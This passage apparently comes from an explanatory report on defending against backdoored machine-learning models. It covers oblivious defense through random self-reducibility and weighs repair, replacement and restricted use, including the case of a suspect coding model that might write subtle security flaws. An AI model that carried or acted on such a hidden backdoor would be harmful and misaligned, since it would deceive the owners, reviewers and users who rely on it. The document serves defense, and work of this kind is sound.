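*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes provably weaken or remove a backdoor, even an undetectable one, without finding out whether the model has one. The methods need only black-box access. They draw on random self-reducibility, a property of some mathematical problems that makes it possible to work out the answer for one input from the answers for other, randomly chosen inputs.

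For example, suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, and a backdoored model answers 100 instead of 21 when the input is 7. To get the right answer without asking about 7 directly, the defender picks a random number, say 5, and asks about 7 + 5 = 12 and about 5. The model answers 36 and 15, and the difference is 21, the correct answer. The attacker can't make the trigger appear in these questions, because the defender chooses the random number after the backdoor is planted. If the model sometimes makes ordinary mistakes, the defender can repeat the process with other random numbers and combine the results.

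This works because the defender knows how the correct answers are related. The guarantees of Goldwasser and colleagues depend on these relations, whatever the attacker has done to the model. For most practical tasks, nobody knows a suitable relation. There is no obvious way to label a stop sign by adding and subtracting the labels of random pictures, or to recover a secure program from the answers to unrelated requests.

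### Repair, replacement or restricted use

Repair makes most sense when the owner has clean data and the original model, and can tolerate some remaining risk. Lethe took about 20 to 35 minutes, compared with over 150 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning. It changed clean accuracy by less than one percentage point on two models without a backdoor, so an owner could reasonably use it without testing for a backdoor first. Weight pruning is much harder to justify without testing because it badly damages clean models. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, pruning them all would damage 999 clean models to treat one.

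Finding clean data can be a bigger obstacle than computing time. Reese and colleagues point out that ordinary photographs are cheap to collect, but medical images and other specialised data may be expensive or hard to get. Some repairs also need triggered examples, which an attacker won't supply.

An owner who replaces a backdoored model doesn't have to prove that a repair worked. If the model was fine-tuned, the owner can go back to the public original and pay someone else to fine-tune it. This is often affordable, but training a large model from scratch usually isn't. The replacement also has to come from a separate source, because a model trained on the same poisoned data or fine-tuned from the same backdoored original could have the same backdoor. For a model that controls a car or protects a network, replacement is still the safer choice when the evidence of a backdoor is strong.

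Restricting how a model is used limits the damage from a backdoor that may still be there. A company could keep a suspect coding model but deny it access to passwords and the internet, and have a person review its code before anyone runs it. This takes staff time and makes the model less useful. It also works only if the owner thinks of the right restriction. For example, keeping passwords away from the model would not stop it from writing a subtle security flaw that the reviewer misses.

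An owner can combine restricted use with repair. Reese and colleagues suggest running a lightweight filter that rejects suspicious inputs while the model is in service, then using the rejected inputs in a slower, offline process to correct the model. Most of those inputs will be false alarms. But if an attacker uses the backdoor and the filter catches it, the owner has a real triggered input and can use it to measure the ASR before and after a repair.
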